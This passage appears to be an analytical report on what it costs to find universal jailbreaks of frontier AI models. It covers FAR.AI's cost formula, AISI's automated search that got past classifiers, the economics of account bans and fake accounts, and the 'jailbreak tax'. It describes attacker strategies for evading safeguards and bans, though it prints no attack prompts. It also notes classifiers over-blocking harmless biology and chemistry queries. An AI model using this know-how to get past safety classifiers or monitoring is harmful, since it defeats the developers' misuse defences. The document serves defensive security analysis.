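The researchers also estimated a cost for each domain. They imagined an attacker who tries attacks from the random pool one by one, gives each a cheap screening test, and spends more only on those that pass. He stops when he has confirmed one universal jailbreak. His expected cost is

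cost = c × [K1 + s × (Kstat − K1)] × (N / W) × R

The first term, c, is the price of one attempt, meaning one request sent with the attack in place. The expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per attack. Every attack gets K1 attempts in the screen, which Timm and colleagues set at eight. A share s of the attacks pass the screen, and each of those gets more attempts until its total reaches Kstat, which is 103.

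N / W is the average number of attacks the attacker must try before one succeeds, where N is the number of attacks in the pool and W is the sum of their success weights. An attack's weight is its chance of passing both the screen and the full test. R raises the cost if the successful attacks resemble one another.

The value of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. The attacker wants to tell an attack that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%. He accepts a 5% risk of wrongly approving the 75% attack, and he wants an 80% chance of approving the 85% one. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so

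Kstat = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]²

The two products are about 0.712 and 0.301. Their sum divided by 0.10 is 10.13, and the square of that is 102.6, which rounds up to 103.

The attacker would have to require at least 85 successes in 103 to keep the risk of a wrong approval at 5%. Timm and colleagues require only 78 when they calculate the weights, and with that threshold an attack with a 75% success rate passes nearly half the time. Requiring 85 would reduce W and raise the estimates somewhat.

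FAR.AI also adjusts each attack's measured success rate before calculating its chance of passing the full test. It treats any rate up to 50% as zero and any rate of 90% or more as 100%. An attack with a measured rate of 75% then has a little over a one-in-three chance of passing, so it counts as about a third of a universal jailbreak.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 4% of attacks pass the screen, and the pool has 1,000 attacks with a summed weight of 10. The average attack needs 8 + 0.04 × 95 = 11.8 attempts, which cost $0.59. The attacker tries 1,000 / 10 = 100 attacks on average, for $59. If the correction for near-duplicates is 1.5, the estimate rises to about $89. Without the screen, the attacker would make all 103 attempts on every attack and spend about $773, including the same correction.

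These are average costs, and because the search relies on luck, some attackers would spend much more. About one in twenty would have to try at least three times the average number of attacks.

### The correction for near-duplicates

The reasoning behind R is that ten variants of one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated jailbreaks do. Timm and colleagues measure how similar two attacks are by the share of building blocks they have in common, excluding any that every attack uses.

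This correction is hard to justify for an attacker who picks attacks at random. If ten attacks in a thousand work, he needs the same number of tries on average whether or not those ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for patches, because a developer who blocks one idea may block all its variants. In the example, an attacker who faces no patches would pay $59.

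R also grows with the number of successes. If m jailbreaks are equally reliable and each pair shares a fraction r of its building blocks, R equals 1 + (m − 1) × r. With an overlap of 5.6%, ten jailbreaks give the 1.5 in the example, and a hundred give 6.5. An attacker facing the second pool would need ten tries on average, but the correction raises the estimate to 65. The estimate for the first pool was 150, so making jailbreaks ten times as common would cut it by only a little more than half. The formula therefore overstates the cost of breaking the weakest models.

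This may explain a contradiction in FAR.AI's figures for hacking on Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24, below the $58 across all domains, but the formula gives $206, the highest of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke Grok. The $24 is spending divided by the number of finds. That measure falls as finds accumulate, while the correction for near-duplicates rises.

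### Estimates by domain

These are the formula's estimates for the two weaker models, with and without the cheap screen:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Hacking | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
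| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in all five domains, again with or without the screen.

The screen reduces the cost by a factor of about five to eleven wherever there was a jailbreak to find. It affects the cost more than any other setting that Timm and colleagues varied. Eight attempts are more than the attacker needs. With three attempts, the median cost across the five domains falls from $164 to $122 on Grok and from $393 to $285 on Gemini. With 30, it rises to $323 on Grok and $979 on Gemini. Grok stayed the cheapest to jailbreak in all these tests, and none of them produced a finite estimate for the two strongest models.

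### Problems with the $14,200 bound

When no attack in a domain is universal, W is close to zero and the formula gives an almost unlimited cost. In those cases, Timm and colleagues set W to 3, using the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably no more than 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average.

This limit applies to random draws from FAR.AI's pool. The pool has over 100 million combinations, so a share of 0.3% would mean more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Other kinds of attack could work much more often.

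The dollar figure is also the same for models whose answers cost different amounts. It should differ, because the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The bounds should also be much lower with the screen, because a rejected attack gets eight attempts instead of 103. The paper doesn't explain either discrepancy.

FAR.AI's spending on Grok allows a rough check of the published bound for biology on Grok, which is $14,200. The first stage of the random search took 40,000 attempts and the whole search cost about $3,700, so an attempt cost nine cents at most. At that price, 333 attacks with 103 attempts each would cost about $3,100, or about $240 with the screen if no attack passed it. These figures leave out any correction for near-duplicates, but they are so far below the published bound that it probably doesn't reflect Grok's own prices.

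FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold is weaker than it looks, because it compares $58 with this bound. The counts of universal jailbreaks among random attacks are better evidence. Universal jailbreaks were at least 21 times as common on Grok as on the two strongest models, and at least six times as common on Gemini. Both ratios take three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks as the upper limit for the strongest models.

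The same method gives a larger gap for the expert-chosen attacks, which succeeded at least 128 times as often on Grok, and at least 77 times as often on Gemini, as on Claude or GPT. One person chose all 500 attacks and reused favourite building blocks, so they amount to fewer than 500 independent tests, but a roughly hundredfold gap is plausible for attackers of this type.

Skilled attackers who build new methods can probably spend less than the bound. AISI's experts often needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 to help with hacking, although they had help that a real attacker would not have. Gleave believes that someone willing to make enough effort can still find a universal jailbreak in any of the four models. According to the programme notes of The Cognitive Revolution, this would take a determined expert weeks for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Three 40-hour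 weeks at $100 an hour would cost $12,000 in labour, less than FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for its random search.

### A stricter success bar lowers the estimate

Timm and colleagues found that their cost estimates fall when an attack has to work on a larger share of requests to count as universal. The real expected cost can't fall as that threshold rises, because any attack that works on 90% of requests also meets a 60% threshold.

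The estimate falls because checking takes fewer attempts at a higher bar. With the same error rates and the same ten-point margin, the formula for Kstat gives 142 attempts at a bar of 60%, 103 at 75% and 25 at 90%. Raising the bar also leaves fewer successful attacks, but the adjustment of success rates reduces this effect, since any attack that measured 90% or more passes automatically.

The margin matters even more. If the attacker wants to distinguish 75% from 80%, rather than from 85%, he needs 441 attempts, and the estimated cost rises roughly in proportion. An attacker who doesn't care about statistical confidence could skip most of this checking and use the first attack that seemed to work. The dollar estimates therefore depend partly on how sure the attacker wants to be, especially for weak models.

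### Successes the graders missed

FAR.AI's red team checked the automatic graders by labelling 600 answers by hand. The graders passed 2.3% of the answers that people judged to be failures and missed 23.6% of those judged to be successes. These errors make Grok and Gemini look harder to jailbreak than they were.

The effect could be large near the 75% bar. If the graders missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76% on average and would reach the bar only about two times in three. In biology, where the graders missed 20 of 60 successes, such an attack would reach the bar less than one time in ten.

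The graders may therefore be part of the reason no biological jailbreaks were found on Grok and Gemini. They can't have missed this many successes with every attack, though, because the same graders passed ten expert-chosen biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, the previous version. The miss rate for a whole search is also uncertain, because Timm and colleagues selected the Grok and Gemini answers so that the graders had passed about half of them. The share of missed successes could be higher or lower in an ordinary batch.

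Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the zeros on Claude and GPT. The 600 answers included 200 chosen at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and human reviewers ultimately judged none of the 200 to be a success. By the rule of three, no more than about 1.5% of those two models' answers were successes, far too few for a universal jailbreak to be common. But these were earlier models, and the sample provides little evidence about a single rare attack.

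### Why some models held and others did not

Timm and colleagues attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's results to more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards. They found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either.

Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-chosen jailbreaks fell from ten to none in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in each of the other four domains. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in the newer version. This fits AISI's evidence that robustness depends more on investment in safeguards than on how capable a model is.

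Biology was the exception on Gemini too, and both companies seem to have filtered it more heavily. The researchers sent every request without an attack and recorded how often the API rejected it before the model could reply:

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 39% | 3–8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
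| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–100% | 0–3% | 3–20% | 6–11% | 81–94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ranges cover the two types of request. Grok and Gemini were both filtered much more heavily in the one domain where no attack succeeded, which suggests that Google and SpaceXAI could have defended the others better. Gleave offers two explanations. Companies began with biology, and he thinks safeguards need about a year of testing and revision before they work well. The line between safe and dangerous questions is also clearer in biology than in chemistry, where the sensitive knowledge often concerns manufacturing and has many legitimate uses.

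However, blocking plain requests isn't enough to make a model expensive to jailbreak. Grok's API rejected 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to jailbreak by the formula. GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected under 3% of them, but FAR.AI found no chemical jailbreak for that model. Its filters may have reacted more strongly to the attacks than to the plain requests, or the model itself may have refused.

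In biology, OpenAI's classifiers probably provided much of the protection. Without them, most of OpenAI's own jailbreak prompts worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used different prompts, but 1,500 attacks on a model that vulnerable would probably have produced some universal jailbreaks.

A few requests needed no jailbreak. When the researchers repeated each plain request ten times, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360, including seven about radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude answered none. The requests that the models answered were all technical questions with no stated purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every openly malicious request, but Gleave says attacks worked nearly as well on those as on the technical ones.

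FAR.AI did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so its ranking doesn't account for how much the safeguards inconvenience users. Gleave says Fable 5 treated his question about how sake ferments as biology and passed him to an older model. Such broad restrictions are easier for a company to accept in biology than in hacking, because requests for help with hacking closely resemble the ordinary programming work that its customers pay for. The test also covered only chat, not agents carrying out hacking tasks over many steps.

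### Tools, bans and cheaper routes

The dollar estimates leave out the cost of building the attacker's tools. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect and adapt the building blocks, write a program to combine them and build working graders. If this took one engineer a month at $100 an hour, it would cost about $16,000, many times the API bill for breaking Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that a person can find some of the building blocks online in about fifteen minutes, but the researchers had to adapt most of them because developers patch well-known prompts.

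The formula has no term for account bans either. Gleave says bans are currently a weak defence because resellers make new accounts easy to get. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500 before a customer can use the latest models. In the $89 example, the attacker makes about 1,770 attempts. If the company banned him after every 200 attempts, he would lose eight accounts before succeeding, along with about $3,900 in unspent deposits. His costs would then depend far more on how quickly the company noticed him than on how rare jailbreaks were.

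Some attackers can avoid the search by buying access to a jailbroken model. In August 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that a subscription chatbot aimed at cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. The service advertised openly and had five price tiers. Customers buy the use of a jailbreak rather than the jailbreak itself, so each pays only a fraction of what it cost to find.

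Open-weight models are another cheap option for attackers. FAR.AI left them out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. In its *Security Stress Test* (2026) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked without changes. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would therefore raise the cost mainly for attackers who need something that open-weight models can't provide.

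### Comparisons since July

FAR.AI does not appear to have published a second edition of the leaderboard by early December 2026, although all four companies have replaced the models tested or soon will. The most relevant newer figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers chemical and biological misuse of 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards.

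For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of about 18 attempts to get one forbidden chemical answer from Gemini and about 71 from Astra, if attempts were independent. This fourfold gap can't be compared with FAR.AI's dollar figures, because Gray Swan used different attacks and counted single breaks. A model that is broken once in 18 attempts may still have no universal jailbreak, while one that is broken less often may have several.

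Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced an index that fills a different gap in FAR.AI's test. The index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks. It scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a developer can't do well by blocking everything. Like the Gray Swan scores, it doesn't measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

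## An automated search that cost a few hundred dollars, and the costs left out of that figure

FAR.AI's dollar estimates cover only static attacks, but AISI has measured the cost of an iterative one. In November 2025 its automated search found universal jailbreaks for about $330 and 660,000 queries against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for about $210 and 800,000 queries against the classifier that reads prompts to GPT-5. AISI published these figures in February 2026, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its classifiers from the outside, and that this attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

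The $330 is about a fortieth of the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI later gave for static attacks on Claude Fable 5. AISI probably got the $330 figure by attacking one of Anthropic's earlier classifier systems, because Anthropic was still trialling its newest, the fourth of its bounty-tested systems, in December 2025.

AISI's search was cheap because each query cost only a twentieth of a cent. The program used 660,000 queries, and bounty participants sent a similar number, 569,000, to Anthropic's third system without getting all eight questions answered. People in these bounties sent roughly 114 queries an hour. At that pace, 660,000 queries would take about 5,800 hours, or $580,000 of labour at $100 an hour.

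Before companies added dedicated classifiers, an attacker needed very few queries. In AISI's tests of May 2024, five attempts at a question were nearly always enough, so someone who wanted 50 answers would have sent at most 250 queries, not counting the few it took to tune the attack. The search against Claude took 660,000 queries, over 2,600 times as many. It still cost only $330, so needing far more queries need not deter an attacker who can automate them.

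### The labour behind the query bill

The $330 doesn't include the months AISI spent developing the method. The automated search dealt only with the classifiers, so AISI also needed a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to get past the model's own refusal training. The figure leaves out that work too, and it doesn't account for AISI's use of accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban.

AISI hasn't published its hours, so any estimate of the full cost depends on assumptions. One person working for three months would put in about 500 hours, which would cost $50,000 at $100 an hour.

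| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the method | assumed: 500 hours at $100 | $50,000 |
| Jailbreak for the model itself | assumed: 10 hours at $100 | $1,000 |
| Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's figure | $330 |
| Total, before the cost of accounts | | $51,330 |

The queries make up about 0.6% of the total. The guess of 500 hours could easily be too low, since six people signed AISI's account of the work. If three of them had worked on it full time for four months, the labour would have cost nearly $200,000. But labour would cost more than the queries under any plausible guess. At $100 an hour, the $330 spent on queries would pay for just over three hours of work, which is less time than anyone needs to develop a new attack method.

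The ten hours for the model's own jailbreak are also a guess. AISI used a basic one and considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on classifiers. Developing one may take longer now. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of this fixed set that gets through has fallen almost fivefold.

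The $210 for GPT-5 is the cost of beating only the classifier that reads prompts. OpenAI's safeguards can also check the answer, so an attacker who got a prompt through might have to spend more to get the answer out.

### Inventing, rebuilding and running an attack

A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce AISI's method, even with AISI's help. Four 40-hour weeks would cost $16,000, a third of the assumed cost of inventing the method. A criminal would probably have to spend more, without AISI's help and because AISI withheld some details and released neither its code nor any working jailbreak.

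If someone released working code, other attackers would pay only for queries, accounts and a jailbreak for the model. The cost of beating the classifiers would fall 150-fold, from about $50,000 to $330, even if the classifiers stayed the same. Keeping the code secret therefore helps the defence more than any plausible rise in query prices would.

Anthropic's draft scale for hacking jailbreaks also separates these costs. AISI's attack, which took months and remains partly secret, would probably get the lowest score for how easily an attacker could obtain it.

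Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers who lack the resources for so many queries or so much development, and would struggle to implement the details. It has a similar aim for newer models, and says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it wanted universal jailbreaks to be "very expensive to produce". AISI's result is consistent with that aim if an attacker has to develop the method from scratch, but not if they can get the finished program.

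### Reuse and patches

A method costs less per target if it works on several. AISI used its method on two companies' classifiers, so half the development cost counts toward each. The table assumes $50,000 for development and $270 for each search, the average of AISI's two bills. It leaves out the cost of accounts and of the jailbreak for the model itself.

| Targets attacked | Cost per target if the method works unchanged | If each later target needs 40 hours of repairs | If each target needs a new method |
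|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,270 | $50,270 | $50,270 |
| 2 | $25,270 | $27,270 | $50,270 |
| 10 | $5,270 | $8,870 | $50,270 |
| 100 | $770 | $4,730 | $50,270 |

Trajectory Labs needed roughly forty hours in 2026 to adapt an earlier attack to Claude Fable 5, with only partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that outside red-teamers who return for each launch bring their knowledge and techniques with them. The repair column is therefore probably the closest estimate for an experienced team, though the hours will vary a great deal from one target to the next.

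Patches matter for a single target too, if the attacker needs access for a long time. If a weapons project requires 12 weeks of answers and the company blocks each jailbreak after two weeks, the attacker needs six jailbreaks. If he can just run the search again each time, at $330 a run, the six jailbreaks cost about $52,000 in total. If he must also spend 40 hours repairing the method after each of the five patches, they cost about $72,000. If every patch defeats the method, they cost about $302,000.

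If the company took six weeks to respond, the attacker would need only two jailbreaks, and the three totals would be about $51,000, $55,000 and $101,000. A slow patch that defeats the method would therefore cost the attacker nearly twice as much as fast patches that each block only one jailbreak. AISI warns that after a developer patches one jailbreak, the attacker can use the same method to look for another.

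Both companies developed defences against this method before AISI published its account on 17 February 2026. AISI had tested GPT-5 on 6 and 7 November and Claude on 27 November, so the defences took at most about 15 weeks for GPT-5 and 12 weeks for Claude, and possibly much less. AISI doesn't say how much the same search would cost against the new defences.

OpenAI can work faster than that before a launch. It published GPT-5.6's system card on 9 July 2026, about five weeks after private red-teaming began, so none of its fixes for what the red-teamers found took longer than that. Anthropic has been slower than it hoped with some of its own fixes.

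Old jailbreaks are less likely to work on a new model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so an attacker who had kept one would probably have to search again, though the program that found it may still be useful.

A model can also become unavailable. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 because of a suspected jailbreak, and Anthropic complied by disabling the model for all its customers. Until Anthropic restored access, an attack tuned only to Fable 5 would have been useless.

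### How bans change the price of a search

A search that sends hundreds of thousands of queries will trigger the classifiers many times. AISI could ignore this because the companies had exempted its accounts. AISI says repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

The number of accounts an attacker needs is the total number of flags divided by the number the company allows per account before banning it. If half of the 660,000 queries raise a flag, there are 330,000 flags. The table shows what the accounts would cost at three invented thresholds and three prices.

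| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | At $0.26 each | At $5 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | $86 | $1,650 | $16,500 |
| 100 | 3,300 | $860 | $16,500 | $165,000 |
| 10 | 33,000 | $8,600 | $165,000 | $1,650,000 |

A better classifier alone would add less to the attacker's costs than banning accounts. If it made the search take ten times as many queries, the query bill would rise from $330 to $3,300. Banning accounts after 100 flags, at $5 an account, would add $16,500 even with the current classifier. The two measures also strengthen each other, because a search that takes ten times as many queries will tend to raise ten times as many flags and so require ten times as many accounts.

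Monitoring an attacker's queries together, as AISI recommends, can make an attack more expensive than judging each query separately. If the company counts flags on each account but doesn't link accounts, the attacker loses only one at a time. Linking them may let the company close hundreds at once, and the attacker then has to pay to make each new account look unrelated to the last.

The lowest price in the table comes from a market in fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what vendors charge to pass the text-message check that websites use when someone registers. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These averages cover more than 500 platforms, such as social networks and shops, so an account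 with an AI company may cost more, particularly if it needs a working payment method.

The cheapest verifications don't always work. When the Cambridge team tried to register US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt and 21% succeeded, each registered account would cost about $1.24.

### Evidence that bans raise costs

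Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months.

These ban totals are poor evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic also bans people for being under 18 or for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, and the totals don't separate the reasons. A ban also doesn't necessarily remove anyone, since a network that replaces every account it loses could add thousands to the count and carry on much as before.

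Anthropic has described networks of this kind. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. A single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The 3,300 accounts in the middle row of the table are therefore well within reach of an organised group, though perhaps not of an individual.

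The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, a 660,000-query search would need about 1,000 accounts. It would probably need more, because the developers' requests could look harmless individually, while a jailbreak search sets off the classifiers. OpenAI's 2025 trial of its enforcement process suggests that two days of such traffic can be enough for a ban.

Anthropic eventually traced the three campaigns, partly through internet addresses and other details of the requests. In one campaign, shared payment methods and coordinated timing suggested that accounts were working together. Anthropic caught another while it was still running, but only after detection tools and investigators had a lot of traffic to analyze. A search of 660,000 queries is about 4% as large as the three campaigns combined, so it would give investigators less evidence.

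Banning an account also does little good once the user has the answer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspended users who had asked about biological weapons and poisons, but that some had already received step-by-step instructions. Someone with a finished jailbreak may need only a few dozen answers and could have them before anyone reviews the account. The search for the jailbreak is easier to interrupt, since it takes hundreds of thousands of queries and produces nothing useful until near the end.

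Companies can't simply ban people after ten flags, because some legitimate users would collect that many by mistake. This is unlikely for an ordinary user. If the classifiers wrongly refuse 0.05% of harmless queries, he would have to send about 20,000 to collect ten flags. But Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025 blocked 3.4% of everyday conversations about chemistry, and at that rate a chemist would collect ten flags in about 300 conversations. Anthropic already bans some people by mistake. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that people appealed, or about 11%.

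Instead of banning an account, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests or limit its access to help with biology and hacking. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users it considers a higher risk. A banned attacker knows he needs another account, but one who is treated more strictly may not notice and may keep paying for queries that are unlikely to work.

### Identity checks

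An attacker can buy phone verifications in bulk, but genuine identity documents are harder to get. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an ID check for organisations that use its API. One analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that the check verified organisations, not the individuals using the access, so one approved organisation could still have many users. A year later, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for government ID, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

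The strictest checks apply to people who want fewer restrictions. Security researchers who apply individually for OpenAI's trusted access to hacking capabilities must show government ID. Since September 2026, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes these accounts harder to steal, which matters because an attacker with a stolen account could skip finding a jailbreak.

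If an ID check raised the price of an account from $5 to $50, the 3,300 accounts in the table would cost $165,000, three times the assumed cost of developing the method. The $50 is an illustration, because no public index tracks the price of identity-verified accounts with AI companies. A check that applies only to some users raises the cost only for attackers who can't avoid it.

### Whether AI agents make development cheaper

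Labour accounts for almost all of the $51,330, so the cost would fall quickly if AI agents could do the work. The security firm Dreadnode has built an agent that chooses attacks, runs them and reports the results. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one person used it to carry out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours.

That is around 225 attacks an hour, far more than anyone could set up by hand. But Llama Scout is an open-weight model, and the agent worked from a catalogue of existing attacks. Dreadnode's result shows that agents can save people time running and combining known methods. AISI spent months inventing a new method, and Dreadnode's test gives little evidence of how much of that work an agent could do.

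Automated searches have had less success against better-defended systems, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 and Trajectory Labs found with Fable 5. Developers can use the same tools, and OpenAI has committed to running automated searches continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use.

Suppose agents cut the development time from 500 hours to 50. The labour would then cost $5,000, plus whatever the attacker paid to run the agents. If each account cost $5 and was banned after 100 flags, he would still need $16,500 worth of accounts, so the largest part of his cost would come from the company's ability to recognise and ban him.

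## Whether a jailbroken model still gives useful answers

Most of the costs so far are for getting a model to answer in enough detail. But a jailbreak can do that and still damage the model's reasoning, leaving the attacker with a less capable model than the one the developer is guarding. AISI checks whether the answers are accurate, while in its bounties Anthropic mainly checks how detailed they are. An attacker who needs reliable answers could therefore find a jailbreak that would win a bounty and still have to keep searching.

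Researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

### Early tests with known answers

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as more compliant. The loss in capability is hard to measure on harmful questions, because judging the answers takes expertise and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without safeguards for comparison.

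Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by getting models to refuse questions that are easy to grade. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition maths problems. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse these subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's safety training would make it refuse. For comparison, they also wrote versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

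They then tried eight jailbreak methods and graded only the questions that the model answered. Some methods barely reduced the model's accuracy at maths, while others removed up to 92% of it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama normally solved 94% of the school problems, but one attack cut its accuracy by 91%, so it solved only about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

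An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model kept. Accuracy losses were not smaller in larger Llama models or greater on harder problems. But these attacks only had to overcome refusals. Getting past a classifier as well may take a more elaborate attack, which could reduce accuracy further.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a small test of two attacks of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, relative drops of 56% and 34%.

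Those percentages understate the damage, because guessing alone would score 25% on questions with four options. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 66% of the answers normally, 10% under the more damaging attack and 32% under the other. Someone asking an open question gives the model no options to guess from. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by the losses, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could develop another that damaged the model's performance less.

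### Smaller losses in stronger models

Four months later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Fifteen of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounties, five from expert red teams and eight from public sources. They ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, a second time with its maximum amount of thinking. To imitate an attacker who tunes an approach, they asked every question in ten different ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak.

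The five tests were all multiple choice: GPQA Diamond, biosecurity facts, virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols, and planning DNA cloning. This table gives the average tax across the 28 jailbreaks, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Biosecurity facts | Virology | Protocols | Cloning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39% | 33% | 32% | 30% | 31% | 33% |
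| Sonnet 4 | 27% | 14% | 34% | 18% | 30% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 10% | 21% | 11% | 27% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 18% | 7% | 11% | 6% | 17% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 6% | 2% | 6% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, was smaller for more capable models, partly because weaker models often failed to understand what the attacker was asking. Nikolić and colleagues had not found this trend with Llama. In transcripts from three of the models, understanding the question had a correlation of 0.79 with answering it correctly, and Opus 4.5 understood some prompts that Haiku 4.5 did not.

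Cloning is the exception, because Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking had a higher tax than Opus 4.5. It scored 97% on that test normally but only 73% under attack. The published scores suggest the test had only 33 questions, which would make each question worth about three percentage points. Still, the models generally lost more on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The average tax across all the models was 22% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on biosecurity facts.

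The value of a jailbreak also depends on what the attacker could use without one. Averaged over the five tests, Opus 4.5 scored 68% under attack, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% with no attack. An attacker who already had unrestricted use of a model as good as Sonnet 4.5, such as an open-weight one, would gain nothing from an average jailbreak of Opus 4.5, but would gain from jailbreaking Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, which scored 76% under attack.

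Anthropic uses a similar comparison in its draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, which gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. The rating also falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic argued that the reported jailbreak had shown only abilities that other models, including GPT-5.5, already offered. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right to ask whether any jailbreak adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere.

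### The attacks that beat classifiers

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the averages mainly describe attacks that would fail. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured how often each jailbreak evaded the current classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts on each of the three models that Anthropic protects with a classifier.

| Jailbreak | Prompts that evaded the classifier | Tax |
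|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated attack | 92–100% | under 5% |
| The closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Some of the most complex attacks | 52–92% | about a third |

The remaining jailbreaks mostly failed to evade the classifier, whether or not they degraded the model's performance. The test used only 25 prompts, so a jailbreak that evaded the classifier on all of them could still have a true evasion rate of about 89%. The test also left out account bans.

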